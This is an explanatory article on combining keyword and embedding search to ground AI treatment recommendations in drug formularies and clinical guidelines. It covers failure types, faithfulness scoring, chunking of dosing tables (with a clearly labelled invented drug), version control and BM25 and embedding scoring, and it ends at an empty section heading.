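# Combined keyword and embedding search for grounding AI treatment recommendations in formularies and guidelines

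## What these systems do and what reliability means

Hybrid retrieval finds text by combining keyword search with search by meaning. Developers of medical software use it to select passages from drug formularies and clinical guidelines for a large language model, a program that learns from very large collections of text to write replies to questions. The model then recommends a treatment based on those passages. Researchers call this grounding, which means basing an answer on supplied source text so that a reader can trace each claim back to it.

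Treatment recommendations need grounding because a language model on its own gives fluent advice that is sometimes out of date or made up. Testing is needed to find out whether grounding fixes this, and how much of any improvement comes from combining the two kinds of search rather than simply giving the model relevant text. Both questions require a careful definition of "reliable", because a recommendation can fail in largely unrelated ways.

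### Formularies and guidelines

A formulary is an approved list of medicines with their doses, indications (the conditions a drug treats), contraindications (the circumstances that rule it out) and interactions with other drugs. Some are national, such as the British National Formulary (BNF), which prescribers across the United Kingdom use. It gives each drug its own entry, or monograph. According to *Development of a BNF drug monograph* (Gardner, 2025), an entry covers the dose for each indication, cautions, side-effects, interactions and monitoring, with separate advice for pregnancy, breastfeeding and patients with poor liver or kidney function. Even a simple change passes from a clinical writer to an independent reviewer and then a senior writer, and a fourth writer checks any new dose.

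Hospitals also keep their own formularies. Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues (2021), in *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System*, describe the American version as a continually updated list of drugs, together with the hospital's policies on how staff may use each one. A committee that may include doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators manages the formulary and tailors it to the hospital's patients. A drug can therefore be a good treatment for a patient but not be on their hospital's formulary.

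A clinical guideline is an official set of recommendations for managing a condition, so a reader starts from the condition and works towards the drug. The usual definition comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), which describes guidelines as statements that include recommendations "intended to optimize patient care" and are informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Guidelines have grown long, and *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a study of German neurovascular guidelines, describes doctors' difficulty in quickly finding the relevant part as a major barrier to following them.

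### An invented patient

In this invented example, an adult is in hospital with high-severity community-acquired pneumonia, a lung infection that began outside hospital. The patient's record shows a penicillin allergy and poor kidney function. The system has to recommend a drug and a dose.

NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, publishes the relevant guideline for England. Its table for adults sorts antibiotics by the severity of the disease and whether the patient can take penicillin. The first choice for high-severity disease is co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin, with a second antibiotic. For patients with a penicillin allergy, the table lists levofloxacin, 500 mg twice a day for five days, by mouth or into a vein. NICE advises consulting a local microbiologist if a fluoroquinolone, levofloxacin's drug class, is not appropriate.

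The table has no adjusted dose for patients with impaired kidney function. A note underneath refers the prescriber to the BNF for that, so a system has to take the drug from the guideline and the dose from the formulary. If it finds only the guideline, it misses the adjustment, and a reader can't tell from "500 mg twice a day" that anything is missing.

### Why the model's own memory is not enough

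Without documents, a language model answers from its parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. People call this store of learned text the model's memory. Es, James and colleagues (2023) describe two limits of this memory in *Ragas*, and both affect drug information. A model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle with facts that the training text rarely mentions.

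Prescribing guidance changes often. In September 2025 NICE cut the antibiotic course from five days to three for children aged 3 months to 11 years with uncomplicated, non-severe community-acquired pneumonia. The BNF changes monthly. Pharmaceutical Press' *August BNF + BNFC Knowledge Updates* (2026) lists 17 significant changes, one dose change and three new monographs for adults in that month, and the May update changed the adult kidney dosing of oseltamivir, a flu drug. A model whose training ended before a change will give the old figure in the same confident tone as a current one, and a more capable model with the same cutoff date will lack the same updates.

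Models also make up information, which is commonly called hallucination. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, list the forms this takes in medicine, including fabricated guidelines, fabricated citations and incorrect treatment protocols. For the invented patient, a model might quote a kidney-dosing table from the NICE pneumonia guideline, although the guideline's antibiotic table leaves kidney dosing to the BNF.

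An answer can also be sound in general but wrong locally. NICE tells prescribers to take account of local data on which bacteria are resistant to which drugs. Those data, like a hospital's own formulary, may not have been in the text the model was trained on.

### Searching first, then answering

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to a language model with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They argued that what a model has memorized is hard to revise or inspect, whereas anyone can read a document collection and replace it. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a search component and a text generator together. In one test, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions written with and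 without retrieval, and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other version more factual in 7.1%. The design is still in use, but these figures are of historical interest only, because the generator was tiny by present standards and the subject was trivia.

Most later systems leave out the joint training and add the retrieved text to the input of an ordinary language model. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies and divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. In advance, software splits the guideline and the formulary into passages, the units that the system stores and searches, and indexes them. A clinician then asks what to prescribe for the invented patient. The system turns the question and the facts about the patient into a query, scores the stored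 passages against it and keeps the best few. It pastes these into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer only from the passages. The model writes its recommendation, ideally with a citation for each claim.

Sparse retrieval scores passages by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. Dense retrieval compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and place those with similar meanings close together. Hybrid retrieval combines the two. Lewis and colleagues used dense retrieval alone, so RAG does not require hybrid retrieval, and a benefit from RAG does not necessarily come from combining the two methods.

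Medical researchers have adopted RAG quickly. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026. Of these, 56.7% covered clinical question answering and 44.6% covered clinical decision support (a study could count under both), while patient education and report writing were less common. Dense retrieval was common, often alongside hybrid retrieval. About three quarters of the studies used public sources, and only 17.2% used an institution's private documents, which are the most likely to contain the right answer for that institution.

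### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the system retrieves the levofloxacin row of the NICE table, and its answer adds that the drug can damage tendons. The claim is true, but the row mentions only disabling and possibly irreversible side effects, not tendons, so the claim must have come from the model's memory. An unsupported statement is a claim that the retrieved text does not back, whether or not it is true. This one is harmless, but the clinician cannot check it against the source, and the next one may be false. A model can still draw on its memory when it is given retrieved text. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it.

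A claim can also be fully supported by its source and still be wrong for the patient. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, a visual summary of the guideline, advises doctors to consider corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, in high-severity disease. An answer that adds hydrocortisone to the invented patient's levofloxacin can cite that advice word for word. The notes to the antibiotic table, on a different page, warn against giving a corticosteroid with a fluoroquinolone. The corticosteroid advice itself has only a pointer to the regulator's restrictions beside it. If the search returns that advice but misses the notes, the model receives no explicit warning. Formulary entries carry the same risk. Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* explains that BNF monographs are meant to be read in full, and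 that a prescriber combining drugs should consult the entry for each.

An answer that contradicts its source is a simpler error. For example, the retrieved row gives levofloxacin twice a day, and the answer gives it once a day. Once a day is plausible, because the same NICE guideline allows levofloxacin "once or twice a day" in some cases of hospital-acquired pneumonia, so the error is easy to miss. But anyone who compares the answer with the retrieved row will catch it.

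The remaining failure is inconsistency, which no such comparison reveals because it appears only when someone asks again. For the same record and question, the system recommends levofloxacin on Monday and doxycycline on Tuesday. Both answers could cite NICE, since doxycycline is one of its options for penicillin allergy in moderate-severity disease. Models commonly choose each next word partly at random, and slightly rewording a question can change which passages the system retrieves. Consistency is agreement between recommendations when the same case is submitted again or reworded. It is worth having, but it doesn't ensure that recommendations are correct, since a system that always gave this patient the unadjusted dose would also be consistent.

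### Why faithfulness and correctness come apart

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. Es and colleagues compute it by having one language model break the answer into separate statements and judge each against the retrieved text:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements in the answer, and |V| is the number of those statements that have support. Correctness means that the recommendation agrees with a reference standard, such as an expert panel or the current guideline. The formula for F does not include such a standard.

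The answer "levofloxacin, 500 mg, twice a day, for five days" makes four claims, and the NICE row supports all four, so F is 4/4, or 1. A pharmacist with the BNF open would still object, because the kidneys clear levofloxacin and this patient's kidneys do so slowly. If the model instead produced a suitable reduced dose from its training, with no BNF passage in the prompt, and only the size of the dose changed, the answer would be right but F would drop to 3/4.

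The source may also be wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved text. For example, if the index still held the pneumonia guideline from before September 2025, the system would faithfully recommend a five-day course for a toddler who now needs three days. *MedMeta* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models draw conclusions from medical studies, cites research showing that current models often accept wrong passages without checking them against what they learned in training. Experiments in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to reason from medical evidence, found that retrieval quality alone does not ensure faithful reasoning.

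"Faithfulness" also has a second meaning. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for citations to documents that actually influenced the answer. A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree, as it did for up to 57% of citations in the paper's experiment. Such an answer gets a perfect score on the formula above. But because the agreement is luck, the model may keep giving the old answer after the guideline changes.

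Faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. On questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, the method of Es and colleagues picked the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time. But the choice was between an answer written with the page and one written without it, a much coarser difference than that between two doses of the same drug. Most medical studies do not measure faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that 41 of the 157 studies they reviewed checked answers against the retrieved text, a count that excludes studies that compared answers only with an outside reference standard.

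## Turning formularies and guidelines into searchable records

A search can return only what the index contains, so a recommendation depends partly on how the index was built. Software, often with people checking it, extracts the text from each formulary or guideline, divides it into passages and labels each passage with details such as the drug and the date. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later, because an answer can match the record it cites even when that record is wrong.

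### Extracting the text

The easiest sources to convert are those that publishers already supply in a structured format. NICE's API lets other programs download its guidelines as XML files that mark every heading, list and table. *Proof-of-concept study of a small language model chatbot for breast cancer* (Griewing, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) used the German guideline from a collection that other researchers had already made machine-readable.

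Many other guidelines come as PDFs, which record where each character sits on the page but often not which table cell it belongs to. *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026) describes software that turns guidelines into process diagrams a computer can run. The software makes the usual repairs to extracted tables by rejoining those broken at a page boundary, merging cells that were split during extraction and deleting rows that held only a decorative line.

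Parsers, the programs that convert pages into text and tables, do well on standard tests. In *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026), Xiao, Qu and colleagues cite two that score above 93 out of 100 for tables on a common benchmark. The score measures how closely the converted table matches the original in structure and content. When they collected 916 real tables of the kinds that parsers tend to get wrong, the best score was 85.03. Because these were hard cases, that score is not an estimate for ordinary tables. But the errors they found included missing cells and values shifted into the wrong row or column, which matter in a dosing table.

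An average score also hides how serious each error is. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at LlamaIndex, which sells a parser, point out in *ParseBench-2* that one wrong digit barely changes the similarity score of a long page. Their benchmark deducts at least ten points out of 100 for an error that could mislead a reader, such as swapped column headers. But its table score at first penalized an inserted decimal point too lightly, as when 35 became 3.5, which would be a tenfold dosing error in a formulary. The best parser scored 90.1 overall, on pages mainly from business and government documents.

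*Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) measured how table format affects a model's answers. GPT-4 Turbo, now well out of date, was given an entire European hepatitis C guideline in the prompt, so search played no part. With the guideline as published, 44% of answers to questions about its tables were correct. Converting the tables from images to CSV files raised this to 60%. Rewriting them as text lists and giving the whole document a consistent structure raised it to 96%. The team asked only five table questions, repeating each one, so the exact percentages mean little. Newer models may need less help with layout, but they still can't read values lost in conversion.

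### How 300 NICE guidelines became 10,195 passages

The next step after extracting the text is to divide it. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for NICE. The team, which is not the Lewis and colleagues who named RAG, downloaded 2,164 documents through NICE's API on 16 July 2025 and kept the 300 full clinical guidelines, which average 9,611 words. They converted the XML into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables with simple symbols.

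Their software first cut each guideline at its main and second-level headings. It then split any piece over 600 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) at a subheading or paragraph break, repeating 50 tokens across the cut. It merged any piece under 200 tokens with a neighbor. This produced 10,195 passages, about 34 per guideline, averaging roughly 280 words each.

The upper limit helps avoid passages that cover several topics, because their embeddings blur the topics together and match no particular question well. The lower limit helps avoid passages such as "Offer a five-day course", which may omit the disease or the age group. But the rules depend on headings and length, not clinical content, and they make no special provision for a long dosing table. They also let in passages with no clinical use. The team left out sections such as lists of committee members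 when generating its 9,296 test questions, but the search still ran over all 10,195 passages.

*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems that differed only in how they divided the source text, a set of textbook chapters on recovery from nose surgery. The baseline cut the text into pieces of up to 1,000 characters. An "adaptive" version kept adding sentences to a passage as long as each was close in meaning to the text before it, up to about 500 words, and then added a short generated heading. Over 30 questions, the adaptive version was 87% accurate and retrieved 88% of the relevant material, compared with 50% and 40% for the baseline.

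That is a large difference, but it comes from one reference text and an old model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. The adaptive passages also had different lengths and extra headings, so the study can't show that the position of the cuts caused the gain. The study also didn't include a comparison without retrieval, though in another experiment fixed-length passages did no better than no retrieval.

Even when a guideline is divided well, a single passage may contain only part of an answer. Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, divided the hepatitis C guideline into paragraphs. Accuracy on open questions was 81.7% when the model received the single best paragraph and 91.7% when it received ten.

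### A dose table cut in the wrong place

Dosing tables show most clearly the harm that splitting a document in the wrong place can do. The drug in this example, zanomycin, is invented. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and a low figure means poor kidney function.

**Zanomycin for pneumonia in adults**

| Creatinine clearance (mL/min) | By mouth | Into a vein |
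|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 600 mg twice a day | 400 mg twice a day |
| 20 to 50 | 300 mg twice a day | 200 mg twice a day |
| Under 20 | 300 mg once a day | 200 mg once a day |

A simple extraction program writes the table out as one line of text. Suppose the length limit then falls just after "Under 20":

> Passage 1: Zanomycin for pneumonia in adults. Creatinine clearance (mL/min), By mouth, Into a vein. Over 50, 600 mg twice a day, 400 mg twice a day. 20 to 50, 300 mg twice a day, 200 mg twice a day. Under 20,
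>
> Passage 2: 300 mg once a day, 200 mg once a day. Swallow the tablets with water.

A clinician asks about a patient whose creatinine clearance is 15. The first passage contains the drug's name and ranks high, but it ends before the dose for this patient. The last oral dose in it is 300 mg twice a day, double what this patient should have. The second passage has the right dose but no drug name, kidney function or route, so neither keyword nor embedding search is likely to find it. Repeating some text across the cut would restore "Under 20" to the second passage, but the drug's name and the column headings are too far back to be included.

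The remedy is to store one record per row and repeat the title and headings in each:

> Zanomycin for pneumonia in adults. Creatinine clearance (mL/min): under 20. By mouth: 300 mg once a day. Into a vein: 200 mg once a day.

Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, tested this approach on 26 Chinese and English guidelines. They made a record for each table row, flowchart step, graded recommendation and headed section. They then measured how often hybrid retrieval returned the exact element that answered a question among the first five results. For table questions, it did so 74.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% when the system stored each element on the page without its surrounding headings. For questions about ordinary text, the new records did worse (43.6% compared with 53.5%) because the section records bundled several paragraphs together.

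Splitting documents at headings put the right page in the first five results for 87.4% of questions, almost the same as the 87.9% for Lin and Du's records and above the 80.4% for 500-character pieces. When Lin and Du limited the retrieved text to 4,000 characters, headings did better, at 93.0% against 88.9%. The case for special records therefore depends on tables. The tests measured only retrieval, not whether a model gave more correct doses.

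### Labels and drug codes

Each record can also carry labels, which are separate fields that software can filter or sort. The last row of the zanomycin table might have these:

| Label | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Zanomycin, with a standard code | Missing the record when a query uses a brand name |
| Indication | Pneumonia | Returning the dose for another infection |
| Population | Adults | Returning an adult dose for a child |
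| Route | By mouth; into a vein | Confusing tablets with injections |
| Version date | August 1, 2026 | Returning a dose that has since changed |
| Source | Formulary entry, dosing table, row 3 | Leaving the clinician unable to check |

A system that needs to filter strictly by route could store one record per cell. But filters also exclude mislabeled records. If someone labels an adult record "children", a search restricted to adults will never return it, however well the words match.

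Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured the effects of splitting and filtering. They encoded the tables and figures of four European heart guidelines by hand and checked each against the PDF. Their system used these passages to look for errors in answers that a model had written from memory. One index kept each table whole, and the other gave each recommendation its own passage, labeled with its strength and the quality of its evidence. Over three runs, the system exposed 42 of 59 confirmed errors with either index, so splitting alone did not increase the number exposed. Filtering for the right guideline raised the figure to 43, and also filtering for the right section raised it to 47. But the researchers already knew which section each question came from. In practice, a clinician would have to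 choose the section or the system would have to guess it.

Standard codes link the different names for a drug. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, assigns codes to ingredients and to specific products, so a brand-name tablet and its generic equivalent link to the same ingredient. The British counterpart is the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices. The World Health Organization's ATC system groups drugs by the part of the body they act on, their use and their chemistry. For example, levofloxacin has the code J01MA12, and the prefix J01MA covers all fluoroquinolones.

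That hierarchy would help in the earlier example of the patient with pneumonia. NICE's warning about corticosteroids names fluoroquinolones, not levofloxacin, but software can connect the two through the first five characters of levofloxacin's ATC code. The codes have to be used carefully, because levofloxacin eye drops have a different code under drugs for the eye. The experiments described here do not isolate how much such codes improve retrieval.

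### Labeled text, relational tables and knowledge graphs

Labeled text keeps the source's own wording, including exceptions that have no predefined field, and it suits both keyword and embedding search. But it handles numbers badly. A search for "creatinine clearance 15" can't reliably rank "under 20" above "20 to 50", because matching words or meanings doesn't check whether 15 falls within a range.

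A relational table, the kind in an ordinary database, solves that problem by storing the lower and upper limits in separate columns, so a query can return the row whose range includes 15. But someone has to choose the columns in advance, and the table omits any advice that fits none of them.

A knowledge graph stores things as points and the relationships between them as links. It suits questions that require several steps. For example, if a patient who is allergic to penicillins is prescribed co-amoxiclav, a program can follow the links from co-amoxiclav to its ingredient amoxicillin, and from amoxicillin to penicillins. It finds the problem even though the word "penicillin" isn't on the prescription. Researchers have also built graphs from guidelines, including one on pneumonia.

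### PharmGraph-Auditor

PharmGraph-Auditor, a system for checking hospital prescriptions, combines the last two forms, tables and a graph. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this combination "hybrid" in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*. The system queries those two stores rather than a keyword or embedding index, so its results are not evidence for hybrid retrieval in the usual sense of combined keyword and embedding search.

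Dose limits, contraindications and other rules with numerical conditions go into the tables. Interactions, allergies and duplicate treatments go into the graph, along with the hierarchy of ingredients and drug classes. A shared identifier connects each drug's entries in the tables and the graph.

A language model helps design the fields by reading sample documents and proposing an addition whenever it finds information the current design cannot hold. A human expert accepts, rejects or generalizes each proposal. For example, the expert might replace separate structures for kidney and liver adjustments with a single one for any restriction. The process ends when several documents in a row produce no valid proposals. Software then converts the drug documents from PDF into Markdown and divides them by section. It sends each section to a language model with instructions specific to its subject,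 so one model extracts doses and another extracts interactions. Each extracted fact is stored with its exact source text.

When a prescription arrives, a language model breaks the review into separate checks. Fixed rules, not the model, then turn each check into a query. Dose checks use SQL, the standard language for relational tables, and allergy checks use Cypher, a language for graphs. Because a drug may have dozens of dose rules, the system first looks for one that exactly matches the patient's age and kidney function. If there is none, it tries a broader rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and finally the standard adult dose. A language model writes the report from the selected rules and flags any missing patient data that a rule depends on.

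Zhu and colleagues first tested the extraction on 100 documents, from which a senior pharmacist had recorded 3,874 facts by hand. The best version found 86% of them, and 87.5% of what it extracted was correct. It did better than simpler extraction methods, but even a reliable query can't make up for facts that the extraction missed or recorded incorrectly.

They then ran the system on real records and prescriptions for 100 inpatients, with five types of check for each. The reference standard contained 37 problems.

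| Method | Share of alerts that were right | Share of problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 100% | 45.9% |
| Hospital's existing rule-based software | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 74.3% | 70.3% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found 26 problems and the old software found 25. The clearer gain was in false alarms, which fell from 23 to 9. Many of the remaining false alarms came from checks on whether a drug suited the patient's condition. For instance, the system flagged saline because package inserts do not list its routine use for dissolving drugs and flushing lines.

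The reference standard weakens the result because it came from the same senior pharmacist, who reviewed the cases a second time with the help of PharmGraph-Auditor's own knowledge base. If that knowledge base lacked a fact, the pharmacist could easily miss the same problem as the system, and that problem would go uncounted.

Another test used more than 1,000 faulty prescriptions that a different language model had written from package inserts. On a combined measure of the two shares in the table, the full system scored 0.86, a model that read the whole insert in one pass scored 0.66, and a model with no documents scored 0.45. This supports giving a model selected facts instead of a long document. But the full system also checked each prescription step by step, so the experiment does not show how much the tables and graph contributed.

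### Outdated versions

An index reflects guidelines as they were when its source documents were downloaded. *GUIDE* (2026) dates NICE's current pneumonia guideline to September 2, 2025, seven weeks after Lewis, Thio and colleagues downloaded their collection. A system still using the 10,195 passages from that collection would make the mistake described earlier with young children's antibiotics.

Differences between guideline versions also complicate testing. Of the 606 claims that Masimov and colleagues' software flagged as contradicting a guideline, 37 followed a different version of it.

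Adding the new text without removing the old is also risky. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models both the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 changes. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases but fully adopted it in only 77.9%. Many failures were omissions, such as a missing condition on who should receive the treatment, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were still clinically correct. The study did not test the models with the new text alone, so it does not show that the old text caused the failures. Telling a much smaller model to prioritize the revision reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the model did not fully adopt significantly more changes.

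Keeping superseded text out of the search is safer. Each record then needs a permanent identifier and the dates it took effect and ceased to apply, so that a monthly BNF update replaces the old row instead of adding a second one. Old rows can stay in an archive for anyone who later needs to know what the system could have retrieved on a given day.

### National and local guidance

Two current documents can disagree, so sorting by date does not settle every conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that approved drug lists and diagnostic thresholds often vary by country, and that models trained mostly on American text may default to American practice.

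Hospitals within one country differ too. In *When Documents Disagree*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used hybrid retrieval over passages divided by section to answer the same questions from 102 patient handbooks from 23 American transplant centers. When two handbooks both addressed a question, the answers differed in a clinically meaningful way in 20.8% of comparisons and directly contradicted each other in another 0.2%. One language model wrote the answers and a language model also compared them, so some of the differences may come from the models. Patient handbooks also aren't formularies. Still, an index that mixed these documents without labeling each with its hospital could give a patient another center's instructions.

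A label for the hospital prevents that mix-up, but it does not establish whether local or national advice should take priority. A hospital may reasonably put its own bacterial resistance data ahead of the national first-choice antibiotic, but it would not want an old local protocol to override a new national safety warning. Someone with clinical authority has to set the order of priority for each kind of advice, and the records have to include enough information for software to apply it.

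Other conflicts appear only when a patient has more than one condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) used a logic program to compare recommendations on SGLT2 inhibitors, which treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. It found 37 pairs that contradicted each other outright and 2,442 that conflicted in particular circumstances, mostly when conditions occurred together. For example, long-term kidney protection is a reason to give the drug, but low blood pressure is a reason to withhold it. Each recommendation is current and correct for its own condition, so version dates and hospital labels would not reveal the conflict.

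## How keyword and embedding search are combined

The system then has to find the records that best match a question. Suppose the clinician treating the invented patient with pneumonia types "levofloxacin dose in renal impairment". Keyword search and embedding search make different mistakes, so there is reason to use both. But developers have to choose how to merge the results, and a common choice can rank general advice above the exact entry the clinician needs.

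### Keyword search with BM25

BM25 scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each word in the query. Lewis, Thio and colleagues used this version on their NICE passages:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k1 + 1) / [f(q, D) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

D is the passage, Q is the query and q is one word in it. The term f(q, D) is the number of times that word appears in the passage, |D| is the passage's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. Developers choose the settings k1 and b. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is a weight for how rare the word is:

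IDF(q) = ln[(N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) + 1]

N is the number of passages in the collection, and n(q) is the number that contain the word. If 5,000 passages in a collection of 10,000 contain "dose", the fraction equals 1 and the weight is ln 2, or 0.69. If only ten contain "levofloxacin", the fraction is about 951 and the weight is 6.86. A match on the drug's name therefore counts about ten times as much as a match on "dose", and the software doesn't need a list of drug names.

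The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and length. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) sets k1 to 0.9 and b to 0.4. With those settings, a passage of average length that mentions levofloxacin once scores 6.86 for that word. A second mention raises the score to 8.99 and ten mentions raise it to about 12, but it can never exceed 13.03. A passage twice the average length scores only 5.77 for one mention, because a long passage is more likely to contain any given word by chance. "Dose" can never contribute more than 1.32, so a passage can't make up for a missing drug name by repeating "dose".

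Lewis, Thio and colleagues also reduced words to their base forms, so that "doses" matches "dose", and removed stop words (very common words such as "the"). Stop-word lists often include "no" and "not", and deleting "no" turns "no penicillin allergy" into "penicillin allergy".

### Embedding search

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers also called a vector. The encoders that Lewis, Thio and colleagues tested produce between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers for each passage. Developers typically train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together and pairs that don't, adjusting it until the matching texts have similar vectors.

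Most systems compare vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the similarity. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a query at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 to a passage at (0.8, −0.6). Many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance, so they only need to multiply and add.

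The system embeds all its passages ahead of time, so it only has to encode each question as it arrives. It then looks for the question's nearest neighbors, the passages whose vectors are most similar to its own. With about 10,000 passages, it can compare the question with every one. Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst (2025), in *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, searched 2.4 million abstracts of medical papers this way in 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for BM25. Systems with very large collections often use approximate methods instead. One of these links each vector to others nearby and follows the links toward the question's vector, which skips most of the collection but occasionally misses a true nearest neighbor.

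High similarity means that two texts are about the same thing, but the patient in a question may still not meet the conditions in the matching passage. Lewis, Thio and colleagues illustrate a good match with a question about dissolving a blood clot through a catheter in someone who has had symptoms for a month. The matching NICE passage, with a similarity of 0.95, recommends considering the treatment when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days. The model should retrieve this passage, but it still has to apply the 14-day limit, which this patient exceeds.

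Some encoders specialize in medicine. MedCPT, which has one encoder for queries and another for articles, was trained on 255 million interactions between users' searches and articles on PubMed, a large index of medical papers. Such training doesn't guarantee better results on other kinds of medical text. General-purpose encoders did better than medical ones on *CliniQ* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 1,000 hospital discharge summaries and 1,246 queries that named diseases, procedures or drugs. *Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that MedCPT's training gives sentences on the same broad topic similar embeddings and blurs details such as diagnostic criteria, but its experiments measured only the accuracy of answers, so they did not test that explanation.

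Another possible cause is a mismatch between the training text and the searched text. In *DR.EHR*, Zhao, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on hospital notes. They paired each 100-word piece of a note with the medical terms in it, the full forms of its abbreviations, and synonyms and related terms from a knowledge graph. They then trained the encoder again on diseases, procedures and drugs that a language model had listed for each piece, including some that the note only implied.

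When the new encoder searched all the patients' notes in CliniQ, it found 64% of the relevant pieces in its first 100 results. MedCPT found 42%, and the best general encoder, about 60 times larger than the new one, found 52%. Without the knowledge-graph stage, the new encoder still found 60%, so most of the gain came from the language model's lists. The same research group built the encoder and the test, and the training and test notes come from the same hospital, so the gain might be smaller at other hospitals. An encoder trained on discharge notes may have no advantage in searching a formulary, which is a different kind of document.

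### What keyword search misses

Suppose a clinician types "Levaquin for CAP, bad kidneys, how much?" Levaquin is an American brand of levofloxacin, and CAP means community-acquired pneumonia. The formulary entry uses the words "levofloxacin", "pneumonia", "renal impairment" and "dose". None of the important words match, so BM25 gives the entry a score at or near zero. An encoder trained on text that uses these names in similar ways can still give the question an embedding close to the entry's.

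Zhao, Chen and colleagues sorted mismatches between search terms and the wording of notes by type. A keyword search for "rheumatoid arthritis" can miss a note that says "RA". A search for "acute renal failure" can miss "acute tubular necrosis", which is one form of it, and a search for "hypertension" can miss a note that mentions only amlodipine, a common drug for it. BM25 was competitive with the encoders overall, and the encoders' advantage came mainly from these cases. Lay terms also cause mismatches. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025) gives the example of a search for "stroke" in papers that say "cerebrovascular accident".

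Keyword search often misses relevant passages outside medicine too. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) reports that on a standard set of 6,980 web search questions, BM25's first 1,000 results did not include the right passage for 988 questions, or 14%. The collection held 8.84 million passages, so a small formulary would probably produce fewer complete misses, but a missing synonym would still lower the right entry's ranking.

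Developers can fix part of this without embeddings by adding synonyms to the query or the index. *Digital Medicines Information at National Scale* (2026) describes a national medicines search that indexes each product under both its generic and brand names. It also accepts misspellings up to five single-letter changes away from a listed name. A search for levofloxacin could therefore also return ofloxacin, a different antibiotic whose name is only three changes away, but the software lists the closest name first.

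*Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) instead has a language model list the brand names for each generic drug. The prompt limits the list to nervous system drugs, to keep out brand names for other kinds of drug. A maintained dictionary such as RxNorm could supply the names without depending on a model's memory.

Neither keyword search nor embedding search is better at matching names in general. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) matched place names with a keyword search that compares fragments of words. This method easily links "Montegomery" to "Montgomery" but can't link "OKC" to "Oklahoma City". Embedding search can link the abbreviation but may miss the misspelling.

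### What embedding search misses

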